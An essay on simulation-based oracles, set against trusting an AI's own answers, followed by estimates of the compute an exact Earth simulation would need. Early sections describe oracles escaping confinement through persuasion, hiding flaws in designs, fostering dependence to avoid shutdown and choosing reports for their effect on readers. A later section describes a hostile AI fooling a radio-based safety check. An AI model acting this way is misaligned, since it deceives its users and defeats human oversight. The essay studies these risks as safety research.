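# Getting Answers from a Simulated Earth Instead of an AI's Own Report

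## Oracle AI and the problem of trusting its answers

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence designed to affect the world only by answering questions. It has no robot arms, bank account or authority to carry out plans. Researchers who worry about machines far more intelligent than their makers have long found this design attractive, because a system that acts on its own plans could do enormous damage if its goals were slightly wrong, while a system that only answers questions seems to let humans decide what to do.

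A capable, untrusted system can do harm through its answers, so much of the writing on oracles is about making those answers honest or limiting what they can contain. A less developed family of proposals would avoid relying on the AI's answers. People would instead run or inspect a model of Earth, make some change in it, and infer the answer from what happens. Such a design can be called a "simulation-based oracle", though this is not the name of an established research programme. The idea has no founding paper and appears in scattered articles and forum posts. Whether it is worth the effort depends on what is wrong with a direct report, meaning an answer that the AI composes itself, in words or in another format it chooses.

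### The channel that confinement leaves open

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concludes that an oracle, an AI that acts only by answering questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives the reasoning. Physically confining the AI is relatively easy. Engineers could put the computer in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), give it no moving parts, surround it with explosives and bury it in concrete. The companion paper favours simple barriers over sophisticated ones because an AI might hack an advanced lock using a blinking light but could not break down a wall without limbs.

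But an oracle that nobody can hear is useless, so at least one channel has to stay open. Through that channel the machine can attempt social engineering, getting people to do things by persuasion or trickery. The paper's evidence that this can work is a set of role-playing games that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky ran around 2002. He played a boxed AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who would earn ten dollars by keeping him in. In three of the five games, he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out using argument alone. Five games with ten dollars at stake are weak evidence of how a trained guard would fare, but they show that someone with ordinary human intelligence can sometimes succeed just by typing. The companion paper asks readers to imagine a committee of extremely persuasive people thinking at high speed in his place. Choosing a gatekeeper of good character would not solve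 the problem, since the oracle could offer an altruist a world without poverty or disease.

Besides persuading people, the oracle could give them the design of a brilliant technology with a flaw that no human engineer would detect. People could also come to depend on its advice so heavily that nobody would dare to switch it off, whatever it did. This could happen even if every answer it gave were true.

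*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also suggests several countermeasures. One is to restrict the oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow an attempt at persuasion, though the paper concedes that even such short answers could push human development in a chosen direction. Another is to ask several different oracles the same question without letting them communicate, so that a lie succeeds only if they all happen to tell the same one. The most practical proposal is spot-checking, which means asking only questions that humans could eventually solve unaided, then picking perhaps a thousand answers at random after the oracle has given them and testing those exhaustively.

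If people spot-check a thousand randomly chosen answers from an oracle and all prove correct, the usual statistical bound (three divided by the number of trials, at 95% confidence) puts the error rate on questions of that kind below about 0.3%. This is good evidence against frequent mistakes but poor evidence against a rare lie on a question that matters. An oracle that lied once in every 100,000 answers would pass the same test about 99 times in 100. Spot-checking also doesn't help with questions that humans could never have solved, which are presumably the ones people would want a superhuman oracle for.

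The companion paper's best argument for oracles is that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe autonomous agent. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an AI that was to run things, but they could all agree that a safe oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately. This seems right, but it assumes that "answer accurately" is a simple instruction. A public argument in 2012 centred on that assumption.

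### Karnofsky's tool AI

The argument began in private a year earlier. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, debated the work of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn was a programmer and a supporter of the institute. Karnofsky saw no need for a machine with goals. In one email he sketched a two-line program. The first line predicts the result of a hypothetical action from a body of data, and the second prints the prediction.

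Five days later Karnofsky sent a longer version. The program first turns the user's request into a scoring rule. It then predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome, and displays the highest-scoring action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions. In symbols, if *D* is the fixed data, *f* the prediction function and *U* the scoring rule, the program reports the action *a* that maximizes *U*(*f*(*a*, *D*)). The program has no step that carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would have to exceed what humans and computers could already do, and he asked Tallinn which part worried him.

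Tallinn answered that it was the prediction function. He had already pointed out that anyone could connect a good predictor to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asked it which data to send over the internet to achieve some goal, then sent that data. Together they would form an agent that relied on the predictor to choose its actions. Karnofsky largely accepted that his machine would be very dangerous in the wrong hands, and said that he feared a human using it to gain control of the world more than he feared the machine itself. The same danger applies to any sufficiently good predictor, including a simulated Earth, even if all its answers are honest.

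In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued publicly for AI that works as a "tool" rather than an "agent". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one, and lets the user overrule it by changing the settings. Tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data, but an agent then executes the action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for a human reader. Since the summarising step contains no instruction to maximise anything, he saw no reason to expect deception in it. He also complained that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had treated an oracle as an agent trapped in a box, with drives of its own that humans must hold in check, whereas his tool had no drives to contain.

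### Yudkowsky's four unexplained parts

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) objected that the program looked safe because its difficult parts were hidden behind function names. He called four components "magical", meaning only that nobody had said how they worked.

One function identifies what the user wants. Another is the world model, a representation inside or outside a machine that predicts how the world would develop under given conditions. A weather service's forecasting program is a limited world model. The tool AI would need one that also covered people, markets and laboratories.

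Karnofsky's planner runs through all possible actions, which no real program could do. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with the Rubik's Cube. A computer can calculate the effect of any sequence of turns exactly, yet it took researchers about fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least twenty moves, and another fifteen to find an algorithm that solves every position in twenty or fewer. A planner has to take shortcuts on open-ended problems, so the plan it returns will depend on which plans its search method generates most easily as well as on the user's goal.

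The remaining component is the explanation to the user. A chess computer's full explanation for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, humans may be unable to verify even that the protein folds as predicted. Yudkowsky expected that after a dozen such answers, users would ask for plans they could understand and write that demand into the scoring rule. The program would then choose its reports by their predicted effect on readers.

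He illustrated the danger with a case adapted from a commenter on the forum. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The program considers possible reports and predicts what the patient will do after reading each one. One report tells him that he will certainly die soon, with 99.999% reliability. The program predicts that he will take his own life after reading it. This report gets the top score because the disease would be gone, the treatment would cost nothing, and the forecast would come true. The choice involves no malice, and the report is not strictly false, because reading it leads the patient to the death it predicts.

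Changing the criterion creates other problems. If the program scores statements only by how good the final outcome is, it may select a false one that leads the reader to a high-scoring outcome. If it scores the reader's happiness, it will favour reports that persuade people to take drugs.

The patient's case does not apply to the program as Karnofsky wrote it, which scores actions and then displays the highest-scoring one by a fixed procedure. He made this point in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, using the example of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. Karnofsky proposed to compute AIXI's best plan, print it by a fixed method that optimised nothing, and let people question it before anyone acted on it.

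Yudkowsky's answer, which matters a good deal for simulated worlds, was that a fixed printing step would have nothing readable to print. AIXI predicts by combining an enormous set of programs, each a possible explanation of what it has observed. It begins with a prior, the weights it gives these explanations before seeing the data, and adjusts them as observations come in. One program might represent the universe as atoms, another as quantum fields, and another as something no human has thought of. All they have in common is that each predicts the next sensory input. Yudkowsky allowed that somebody might build an oracle with human-readable internals, but thought it would be hard at the least.

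The machine would also have to choose which effects of an action to report, because every action has countless effects and it could never finish listing them all. If it had no information that people value music, it might recommend a way of freeing up computer storage without mentioning that this would erase everyone's music collection.

Karnofsky replied that ordinary software had met such problems many times. He could not make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, but the route map lets him understand and check the result. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and its individual recommendations would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for explaining them. Neither man had looked into it, and they did not resolve the question. Yudkowsky seems to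 have had the stronger argument about AIXI, which lacks a readable picture of the world, but that does not show that a model designed from the start for people to inspect would lack one too.

### Asking and looking

The exchange runs together several reasons for distrusting an oracle, and a simulation bears on them very differently.

The AI may not know the answer, perhaps because its data is thin or its prior badly chosen. Karnofsky himself raised the possibility that a flaw in an AI's world model could stay hidden until the AI had substantially changed its surroundings. An oracle faces a similar problem whenever someone asks about an untried policy. Alternatively, the AI may know the answer and mislead, either because it has goals of its own or because, as with the patient, something in the program selects reports for their effect on the reader. Or the answer may be true but impossible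 for humans to check, like the claim about the protein. An honest oracle then leaves its users no better placed than a dishonest one, since they must take the answer on faith either way.

A simulation is mainly meant to prevent misleading answers. Suppose a government wants to know what would happen to wheat prices if the Suez Canal closed for a year. An oracle that reports directly will produce a sentence or a chart that some internal process selected over others. With a simulation, people close the canal in the model, let a simulated year pass, and look at the prices in the simulated markets. If the model works as intended, its harvests and shipping rates do not depend on who will read the results.

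Two of Yudkowsky's four components also become less pressing, because the users set the goal and choose which change to try. However, they can test only the plans they can think of. The explanation is still needed, since somebody has to find the wheat price in a very large model and display it, but that step could be a measurement instead of an argument addressed to the reader.

A simulation makes answers somewhat easier to check. Observers could follow the simulated year month by month and see the ships reroute before the prices moved, which would give them more to examine than a bare conclusion, although a long chain of visible events can still be too complex for people to understand. A simulation does not make up for missing knowledge. If the model represents farmers incorrectly, it will produce the wrong wheat price, and may do so in convincing detail. The protection against deception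 also depends on who built the model, because an untrusted AI could have built the misleading answer into it before anyone looked.

Karnofsky's two-line program would fit either arrangement, because he never specified what form the prediction took. It could be a statement about the world, in which case printing it amounts to asking an AI what would happen, or a modelled world in some later state, which people could inspect for themselves. Later in the same correspondence, he remarked that a perfect simulation of the entire real world seemed infeasible. He was explaining why nobody could train a general intelligence by trial and error, but anyone hoping to consult a copy of Earth faces the same obstacle.

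## How a simulated Earth would be used to answer a question

If someone built a good simulation of Earth, people would probably use it much as epidemiologists use computer models of disease. They would run the simulation twice, once with some change and once without, and compare the two histories.

A simulation that respects the laws of nature and lets researchers vary the initial conditions would be the "holy grail" for many forms of research, according to Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*. It would give better answers to counterfactual questions, which are about situations that differ from the actual one in a specified way, and would help separate causes from correlations. For example, countries that hand out more bed nets might have fewer malaria deaths because the nets work or because those countries are richer, and it is hard to tell which from real data. In a simulation,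 researchers could add nets without changing the countries' wealth.

### From a question to a count of deaths

Suppose a health agency wants to know whether releasing modified mosquitoes that cannot carry the malaria parasite would reduce malaria deaths over the next ten years.

The agency first needs a simulator, a program that takes a description of the world at one moment and calculates the description a moment later. Repeating the calculation produces a history. An exact simulation would track every atom, or something smaller. An approximate simulation would track only summary quantities, such as the number of infected people in each district.

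The simulator then needs a starting state that includes where people live, how many mosquitoes there are, how much rain has fallen, and which parasites resist which drugs. No survey covers all of this. The agency would do better to prepare many starting states, all consistent with its measurements, than to rely on one that may contain an error that affects the answer.

The intervention is the change the agency makes to the simulated world to see what follows. The right one depends on whether the agency wants to know the effect of the mosquitoes themselves or of the whole policy of releasing them. The programmers could make ten million mosquitoes appear over a river valley one morning. Nobody in the simulated world would have planned or paid for them, so the run would leave out the clinics that lost funding to the release and the villagers who objected to it. Alternatively, the programmers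 could change one vote on a ministry committee and let the simulated officials organise the release themselves. This is closer to the agency's actual decision, but the difference in deaths would then reflect the whole policy, including budget cuts, and not just the mosquitoes.

After ten simulated years, a procedure called the readout turns the state of the simulation into an answer people can use, in this case a count of malaria deaths. An approximate simulation may already track that number. With an exact one, somebody would have to write a program that finds people, parasites and deaths among the atoms, which is itself a hard problem. The resulting count could be better than any real statistic, because it could include deaths that no simulated doctor saw.

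A single pair of worlds shows very little, however. A drought or a civil war might happen in only one of them and change the number of deaths far more than the mosquitoes do. So the agency has to repeat the comparison many times.

### What a thousand pairs of worlds would show

Suppose the agency runs 1,000 pairs of worlds, with the release happening in only one world of each pair. (The numbers in this example are invented.) On average, the world with the release has 40,000 fewer malaria deaths than the other. But the difference varies widely between pairs, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 200,000 deaths.

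The standard error measures how much the average itself would typically move if the agency ran a fresh set of 1,000 pairs. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs:

200,000 / √1,000 ≈ 6,300

The usual 95% range therefore runs from about 28,000 to 52,000 fewer deaths. In this simulator, the release almost certainly saves lives on average. Halving the width of this range would take four times as many pairs.

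If the differences follow a bell curve, though, the world with the release has *more* deaths in about 42% of the pairs. Many of those pairs may differ for reasons that have nothing to do with mosquitoes, so it would be premature to conclude that the release has a 42% chance of doing harm.

*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) explains that the same problem affects real agent-based disease models, which represent each person separately and use random numbers to determine events such as who infects whom. The computer generates these numbers in a fixed sequence from a starting value called a seed. Modellers often give both runs the same seed, hoping that chance will affect both worlds in the same way. But most of these models draw every random number from one sequence, so once one run uses a number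 that the other does not, everyone simulated after that point may get a number meant for somebody else. A person in a distant town may then fall ill in one world and stay well in the other, even though the vaccine under study was never used near them. As a result, measures that can only help sometimes appear to cause deaths.

Their remedy is to give each kind of decision its own sequence and each simulated person a fixed place in it. A newborn's place depends on a random number drawn for a parent, so an extra birth in one world does not shift everyone else's luck. The gain follows from the formula for the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a difference between two outcomes *X* and *Y*:

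var(*X* − *Y*) = var(*X*) + var(*Y*) − 2 cov(*X*, *Y*)

The last term, the covariance, is larger when outcomes in the two worlds rise and fall together, and it reduces the noise in the comparison. In the mosquito example, suppose the two worlds in each pair were equally variable and had zero correlation. If the agency could raise the correlation to 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference would fall from 200,000 to about 63,000, and 100 pairs would give the same precision as the original 1,000.

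Klein and colleagues measured how much matching the random numbers reduces the number of runs needed. In their model of a package of treatments against severe bleeding after childbirth, matching cut the runs needed to estimate maternal deaths to a given precision by a factor of 38 when 10% of mothers received the package. At 90% coverage the reduction was only about threefold, because the treatment itself made the two worlds less alike. Another model compares continuing a male circumcision programme against HIV for five years with ending it. Matching cut the runs needed to estimate the infections averted by a factor of 24 after five years, but only 2.3 after 20 years and 1.4 after 50. People in this model infect one another, so the programme eventually affects nearly everybody and the paired worlds become less alike.

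Pairing therefore helps most with small changes over short periods. It would probably help less in a simulated Earth than in the HIV model, which had an initial population of only 10,000, because weather, trade and news would spread the effects of a change more widely. For a question about conditions fifty years ahead, the agency might need nearly as many runs as it would without pairing.

Matching would also make the 42% figure more informative. A few of the matched HIV runs still had more infections when the programme continued, and in those runs the programme had caused the extra infections through a chain of events. If a good share of matched mosquito worlds still went badly, the agency would have reason to worry and could trace how it happened.

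The standard error measures sampling noise, not whether the simulator is right. Suppose its makers assumed that people would keep using bed nets after the release, but many would actually stop, and the true benefit is 10,000 lives. Every pair of worlds would contain the same mistake, so the average would settle on 40,000 however many pairs the agency ran. With 100,000 pairs, the standard error would fall to about 630, and the agency would be more confident in the wrong number. The agency also couldn't use the standard error to detect an answer that an untrusted AI had built into the simulator. Only evidence from outside the simulation, such as the known results of past releases, could expose such errors.

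### Previewing a plan

In the mosquito case the agency knows in advance what to count, but people dealing with a powerful AI might want to see everything its plan would bring about, so that they could veto it. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions "preview functionality", by which an AI would describe its actions before taking them. A comment under *Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, an online reference site about AI safety, describes a fuller routine. The AI describes its plan and the probable consequences, people check them, the AI acts, and people look at the results before giving the next order.

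An AI that previews a plan by describing it has to choose which effects to mention, a weakness Yudkowsky also found in tool AI. *Superintelligence 15* points out that an AI that is wrong about human values, and doesn't know how it is wrong, can't be relied on to mention the effects people would mind.

A simulated preview would be an improvement, because people could look wherever they liked. In Yudkowsky's case of the erased music collections, anybody who visited a simulated home and tried to play a song would discover the problem. But the simulated future would be too large to inspect fully. In a world of eight billion people, a thousand inspectors who each followed one person for a year would see about one part in eight million of that year's human life. They would readily catch changes that affect everybody, but would often miss harms that are rare or build up over decades.

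Inspection also takes people's time. One participant in the Arbital discussion objected that consulting humans on every medium- or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. The humans would often need other AI systems to help them decide, and those systems would need human decisions too.

A far more ambitious preview came up in an online discussion about "seed AI", a program that could improve itself until it was much more capable than its makers. The person who started the discussion wanted a backup plan in case such a program proved easy to build before anyone had worked out how to give it a full account of human values. One idea was to have the AI simulate the entire Earth many times, years or decades into the future, with a different random seed each time. A team of people would then choose which outcome should become real. The proposer expected many of the outcomes to be incomprehensible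 or dangerous to look at directly, so they thought the team should mostly judge the processes that led to them.

One participant asked how the team could avoid choosing a world that did well for a few decades and failed a century later. The proposer suggested running each simulation until the hoped-for future had arrived in it. Another participant argued that the AI could not faithfully simulate a future containing itself, or an equally capable AI, faster than real time, because it would have to reproduce all of that AI's thinking. If so, the simulated futures would have to end whenever someone in them switched on such an AI.

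The same critic later accepted that this limit does not apply to a rough simulation, since people imagine their own futures all the time. But a rough simulation has to leave things out, and the critic saw no reason to trust an AI to choose what to leave out if people did not already trust it to act. Relying on such a simulation might be reasonable for adjusting the weather a week or two ahead, where a small mistake would not end life on Earth, but much less so for choosing the future of civilization. This problem of trust seems to me the most serious objection to the scheme, because it applies even if the AI has unlimited computing power and people have unlimited time to look.

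The proposal also fails to separate the effect of a policy from luck. Runs that differ only in their random seed differ only by chance. In the mosquito example, the best of the 1,000 pairs would probably show nearly 700,000 fewer deaths, against an average of 40,000, but a ministry could not reproduce the particular rains and chance meetings that led to that result. It makes sense to choose the policy with the best average over many runs. Choosing the best single run makes sense only if the AI can then steer the real world along the same path, and an AI that does so is no longer an oracle.

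A discovery made in a lucky run, however, can still hold in the real world. If simulated scientists happen to find a malaria vaccine, and the simulated biology is accurate, the same vaccine will work in reality.

### Having simulated people do the research

This suggests a different use for a simulated Earth. Instead of testing a plan of their own, people could let the inhabitants work on a problem and send back the solution. A thought experiment called counterfactual civilization simulation develops the idea in detail. It began as an answer to an exercise that Johannes Mayer set for people applying to join his research project in 2024. The exercise asks for a plan that would save the world with very high probability, and it grants the planner four assumptions:

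- A discrete model, in which even time advances in separate steps, can describe reality perfectly.
- The planner can instantly compute anything that is computable with finite memory.
- The planner knows the current state of the world perfectly.
- The planner knows the laws of physics perfectly.

Whether anything close to these assumptions could hold is a separate question. Together they provide the simulator, its starting state and the power to run it. Most of the plan is about the intervention and the readout, which the assumptions don't provide.

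The applicant also added a rule that the planner may not tell any real person about the computer or ask for advice on using it. Without this rule, the obvious plan would be to give the problem to the best AI safety researchers. The applicant's plan instead gets their help by copying them.

The planner begins in the real world by filling a designated area, the "vessel", with researchers, offices, laboratories and farms. The group must be large enough to found a lasting population. The computer locates the vessel by a distinctive marker, because a model made only of particles has no labels for people or buildings. The computer copies the vessel's contents, runs its model of Earth backwards about two billion years, places the copy on the surface and runs the model forward again.

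Going so far back would give the researchers time. The applicant guessed that the real world had between two and 30 years left to solve the problem. On the ancient Earth, the researchers could take as long as they needed, with nobody else rushing to build a dangerous AI. They would repopulate the planet and, the applicant hoped, found a civilization saner and better at cooperating than the present one. Its members would know that they lived in a simulation and how to send a message out of it.

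Two parts of this look doubtful even if one grants the assumptions. Running physics backwards works only if each state of the world has a single possible past, which may not be true even if we know the laws perfectly. The applicant chose the date by guessing when the air first held enough oxygen, but most geological estimates put oxygen at that time far below today's level, too low for people to breathe. A date a few hundred million years ago would fix this and still leave plenty of time.

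The computer simulates only the solar system, as a sphere of fixed radius around the Sun. This is a precaution against distant aliens or their AIs reaching the simulated Earth and taking control of it. The applicant admitted knowing little astrophysics and was unsure whether cutting off the rest of the universe would cause problems, for example by removing cosmic rays or the gravity of the galaxy's central black hole.

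If the civilization dies out, another intelligent species might evolve, or a hostile AI might take over, and write the message instead. To guard against this, the computer also counts the photons leaving Earth's atmosphere at radio or mobile phone frequencies. If a hundred years pass without enough of them, the simulation stops and returns an error message, with a few snapshots of the place where the vessel landed. The threshold must be too high for Earth's natural glow and reflected sunlight to reach.

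Checking for radio use would detect an empty planet, but it is a weak test of whether the right people are still in charge. A dictatorship would use radio too, and so would a hostile AI that had killed everyone, especially if it had read the founders' notes on how the check worked. The applicant recognised that the civilization might go insane instead of dying, and listed better safety checks among the things still to work out.

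The simulation also has to end, because even an infinitely fast computer cannot return the result of a calculation that runs forever. It stops when a prearranged "signal event" occurs. By then the inhabitants should have built an output vessel, similar to the original but with a different marker, and put their findings inside. The computer finds this vessel and passes its contents to the planner, who carries out the instructions.

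The applicant expected the message to include at least the code for a safe AI that could protect the world, and perhaps brain scans of the inhabitants so that they could join the people outside. If safe AI proved impossible, the message might contain a more ordinary plan for preventing dangerous AI or, failing that, help with other threats such as engineered diseases. The applicant called all this speculation because whoever wrote the message would be much smarter than the planner.

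That last point brings back much of the original problem with oracles. The planner acts on a message from a far more capable author and may well be unable to check it. The applicant even thought that a friendly AI built by the civilization would probably write the message. One advantage over questioning an untrusted AI is that the chain of authors begins with people the planner chose. But thousands of generations might separate those people from the message, and the plan provides almost no way to see what happened in between.

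With free computation, the planner could also check the result by running the simulation a hundred times with different founders and comparing the messages. Agreement among them would be some evidence that the answer did not depend on one civilization's mistakes, though weaker evidence if all the founders had started with the same mistaken ideas.

The applicant acknowledged that the plan was unfinished. It still lacked a way to choose the founders and their equipment, and perhaps enough usable energy to keep the civilization alive for as long as it needed. The applicant was also suspicious of the plan because it had grown out of the first large idea that came to mind.

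### Defining a goal without running the simulation

The applicant suggested that the same idea might help in the real world, where nobody has an infinitely fast computer. People would describe the simulation mathematically, without running it, and give an AI the goal of satisfying whatever the civilization's message would specify. A description can pick out an answer that nobody has calculated, just as "the number of grains of sand on Earth at noon today" picks out a definite number. The AI would have to work out what it could about the message by reasoning.

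This removes the need for instant computation but leaves what the applicant called the big obstacle. Somebody would still have to specify the laws of physics precisely enough to define an Earth with people on it for what might be billions of years. The civilization would also have to send a mathematical expression that the AI could use as its goal, instead of instructions for a human planner.

The scheme has several other requirements that the thought experiment avoided. People would need to know how to build an AI that reliably pursues a mathematically defined goal and can reason about itself as part of the world it is changing. They would need safe ways to test the scheme before relying on it, and they would have to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI in the meantime. The applicant judged the scheme safer but harder to achieve than QACI, a related proposal that also defines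 an AI's goal through a counterfactual.

The change also gives up the main attraction of a simulated Earth, which is that people can at least hope to look inside the running simulation and see how the civilization reached its conclusions. If the simulation never runs, they must rely on the AI's own estimate of what the message would be. Because the AI then acts on that estimate, people would have to trust the AI more than they would have to trust an oracle.

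## What an exact simulation of Earth would require

The plan to copy a civilization relied on being able to run an exact simulation of Earth. Rough arithmetic suggests that nobody could run one with ordinary computing methods, and that measuring the planet well enough to start one may be even harder.

Old video games show on a small scale how much computing power an exact simulation can require. According to the essay *Simulation Inferences*, a program that imitates the circuits of Pong (1972) transistor by transistor runs at no more than ten frames per second on a 3,000 MHz processor, and would need roughly 15,000 MHz to keep up with a television. A program that only draws the two paddles and the ball in the right places needs far less computing power, and the player sees the same game.

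### Storing the planet

Earth contains about 10^50 atoms. Suppose each one takes 100 bits to describe. The cryptographer Ralph Merkle found that describing an atom in a brain takes at most 100 bits, and *Simulation Inferences* also cites a more efficient encoding that needs only 24.5. A simulation has to record how atoms move as well as where they are, so 100 is a reasonable round number.

10^50 atoms × 100 bits = 10^52 bits

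Memory that stored one bit per atom would need a hundred times as many atoms as Earth has. Physics allows denser storage in principle. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer limited only by the laws of physics could store about 10^31 bits, though nobody knows how to build one. Storing the planet's state would take 10^21 kilograms of such computers, roughly the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid.

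A list of atoms also leaves out much of the physical state. Electrons determine which molecules bind to each other, and they obey quantum mechanics, in which the particles in a group generally can't be described separately. Writing out the exact state of *n* particles, each with two possible conditions, takes 2^*n* numbers. For 300 particles, that is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

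The physicists Ringel and Kovrizhin studied the limits of one family of methods, quantum Monte Carlo, on systems with certain unusual features, as Bostrom (2025) notes in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*. Simulism's online article *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis* describes their result too broadly, crediting them with proving that simulating a few hundred electrons would take a memory with more atoms than the universe contains. Bostrom adds that simulators could use quantum computers, which hold a quantum state in their own particles instead of writing out all the numbers. This would avoid the memory problem, but people cannot read a quantum state out in full, so they would see only a sample of what was in the machine.

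Another worry is that computers work in discrete steps while known physics looks smooth. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has argued that a lattice of bits could not reproduce Lorentz invariance, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant speed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, disagrees that this is a special difficulty. An oracle's users could probably tolerate slightly broken symmetries anyway, if the errors were too small to affect the answer.

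### Paying for each update

An ordinary program calculates the new state of the world and writes it over the old one, which erases the old one. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing has a minimum cost. As Lloyd explains the argument, the laws of motion never destroy information, so an erased bit has to go somewhere. It ends up in the random motion of molecules, which means heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can produce is

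*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), an introduction to machine learning for device physicists, reports that experimenters confirmed the limit in 2012 and demonstrated a quantum version in 2018. Present-day chips produce far more heat than this minimum.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the limit is roughly 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. If each update of the simulated planet erases every bit once, it costs

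10^52 bits × 3 × 10^-21 joules ≈ 3 × 10^31 joules

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 joules per second, so one update would use as much energy as the Sun produces in about 21 hours.

To follow the fastest vibrations of atoms in molecules, which take around ten femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), a program needs to update the simulation about once every femtosecond. Each simulated second therefore takes 10^15 updates and as much energy as the Sun emits in about 2.4 trillion years, roughly 170 times the present age of the universe. The health agency with the modified mosquitoes wanted two thousand runs of ten simulated years each.

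### Ways to cut the bill

The most promising way around Landauer's limit is reversible computing, because the limit applies to erasing information and a computer doesn't have to erase. Some operations, such as swapping every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0, lose no information because the input can always be worked out from the output. These can in principle run without producing any heat. Others, such as AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, lose information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. But a gate that also keeps its inputs can do the same job, and in 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that reversible operations alone can perform any computation. The machine keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to clear its memory. As far as anyone knows, the laws governing atoms are also reversible, so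 a simulation of atoms seems well suited to this kind of computing.

The machine would still make mistakes, and correcting a mistake means erasing the wrong value, which takes energy. If it had to correct one bit in a billion at each step, simulating one second would take about 2,400 years of the Sun's output instead of 2.4 trillion. The machine could run all 2,000 of the agency's worlds side by side at normal speed on the Sun's entire output only if it made no more than about one correction for every 10^23 bits updated. No law of physics seems to forbid this, but the hardware would have to be extraordinarily reliable.

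Reversible computing does not remove the limit on speed either. Lloyd showed that a computer's energy limits how many operations it can perform per second, and that a kilogram of matter allows at most about 5.4 × 10^50. With one operation per bit per step, which is very optimistic, the simulated Earth needs 10^67 operations per simulated second. Keeping up with the real Earth would take the full energy of about 2 × 10^16 kilograms of matter, a little less than twice the mass of Mars's moon Phobos. The machine would have to contain this energy but would not necessarily use it up. Dividing the work among more processors would not help, because each would get a smaller share of the energy and run more slowly.

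Colder hardware saves much less energy. Landauer's limit is proportional to temperature, so if the computer could release its heat into deep space at 2.7 kelvin, each erasure would take about 1/110 as much energy. A simulated second would then take around 21 billion years of the Sun's output, roughly double the Sun's lifetime. The computer would also need an enormous radiator, because cold surfaces give off heat very slowly. At 3 kelvin, a surface would need more than ten trillion times the Sun's area to radiate as much as the Sun does.

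Sandberg and two co-authors have claimed that a civilization could compute far more by waiting. The universe's background radiation cools as the universe expands, and in the distant future a given amount of energy might erase 10^30 times as many bits as it does now. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that this is mistaken. Erasing bits uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of maximum disorder, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature. Temperature matters only if the waste has to go into the background radiation, and today's universe has many other places to put it. They conclude that a civilization has no reason to wait as long as it has unused matter within reach. The background would also take about a trillion years to reach its lowest temperature, so waiting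 for that is not an option for a question about malaria.

A program could also save work by updating only what changes, or by reusing results it has already calculated. *Simulation Inferences* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. Bill Gosper's Hashlife program stores recurring patterns and looks up what happens to them, which can be vastly faster than recalculating every square. This works because the patterns recur exactly. In a warm planet, every atom jiggles constantly, and two lumps of rock never have their atoms in exactly the same places and moving in the same way. A program could treat them as the same only by ignoring the differences, which would make the simulation approximate.

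Even after drastic cuts like these, simulating what remains atom by atom would take a large amount of energy. The bodies of eight billion people contain about 6 × 10^37 atoms, less than a trillionth of Earth's total. Simulating only those atoms, without air, food or mosquitoes, on a computer at room temperature would take more energy for each simulated second than the Sun emits in a year.

### Simulating only what people notice

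Another approach needs much less computation because it leaves out most of the atoms. It comes from the debate about whether our own world is a simulation, which owes its modern form to Bostrom's paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). Bostrom agreed that nobody could simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level without radically new physics. But he argued that a computer could give simulated people a realistic experience by simulating only enough to stop them noticing anything wrong. It could leave out the microscopic structure of Earth's interior, and fill in the details visible through an electron microscope only when somebody looked.

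Bostrom estimated that simulating all of human history would take roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations, most of them for simulating brains. About 100 billion people living for 50 years each makes 1.6 × 10^20 seconds of human life, and the estimates that *Simulation Inferences* collects for one brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. The product is about 10^33 to 10^37 operations, close to Bostrom's range. He also estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, so it could simulate all of human history in about a millionth of a second. Simulating Earth atom by atom, by contrast, would take at least 10^67 operations for each simulated second.

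The saving is huge, but most of it is no use to an oracle. Suppose a malaria parasite in one simulated patient might mutate so that a drug stops working, and nobody would see it happen. When a doctor later tests the patient's blood, the computer has to supply a result, and the doctor will believe either one. But the health agency wants to know how often the drug will fail on the real Earth, and the computer can give a useful answer only if it already has an accurate model of how parasites mutate.

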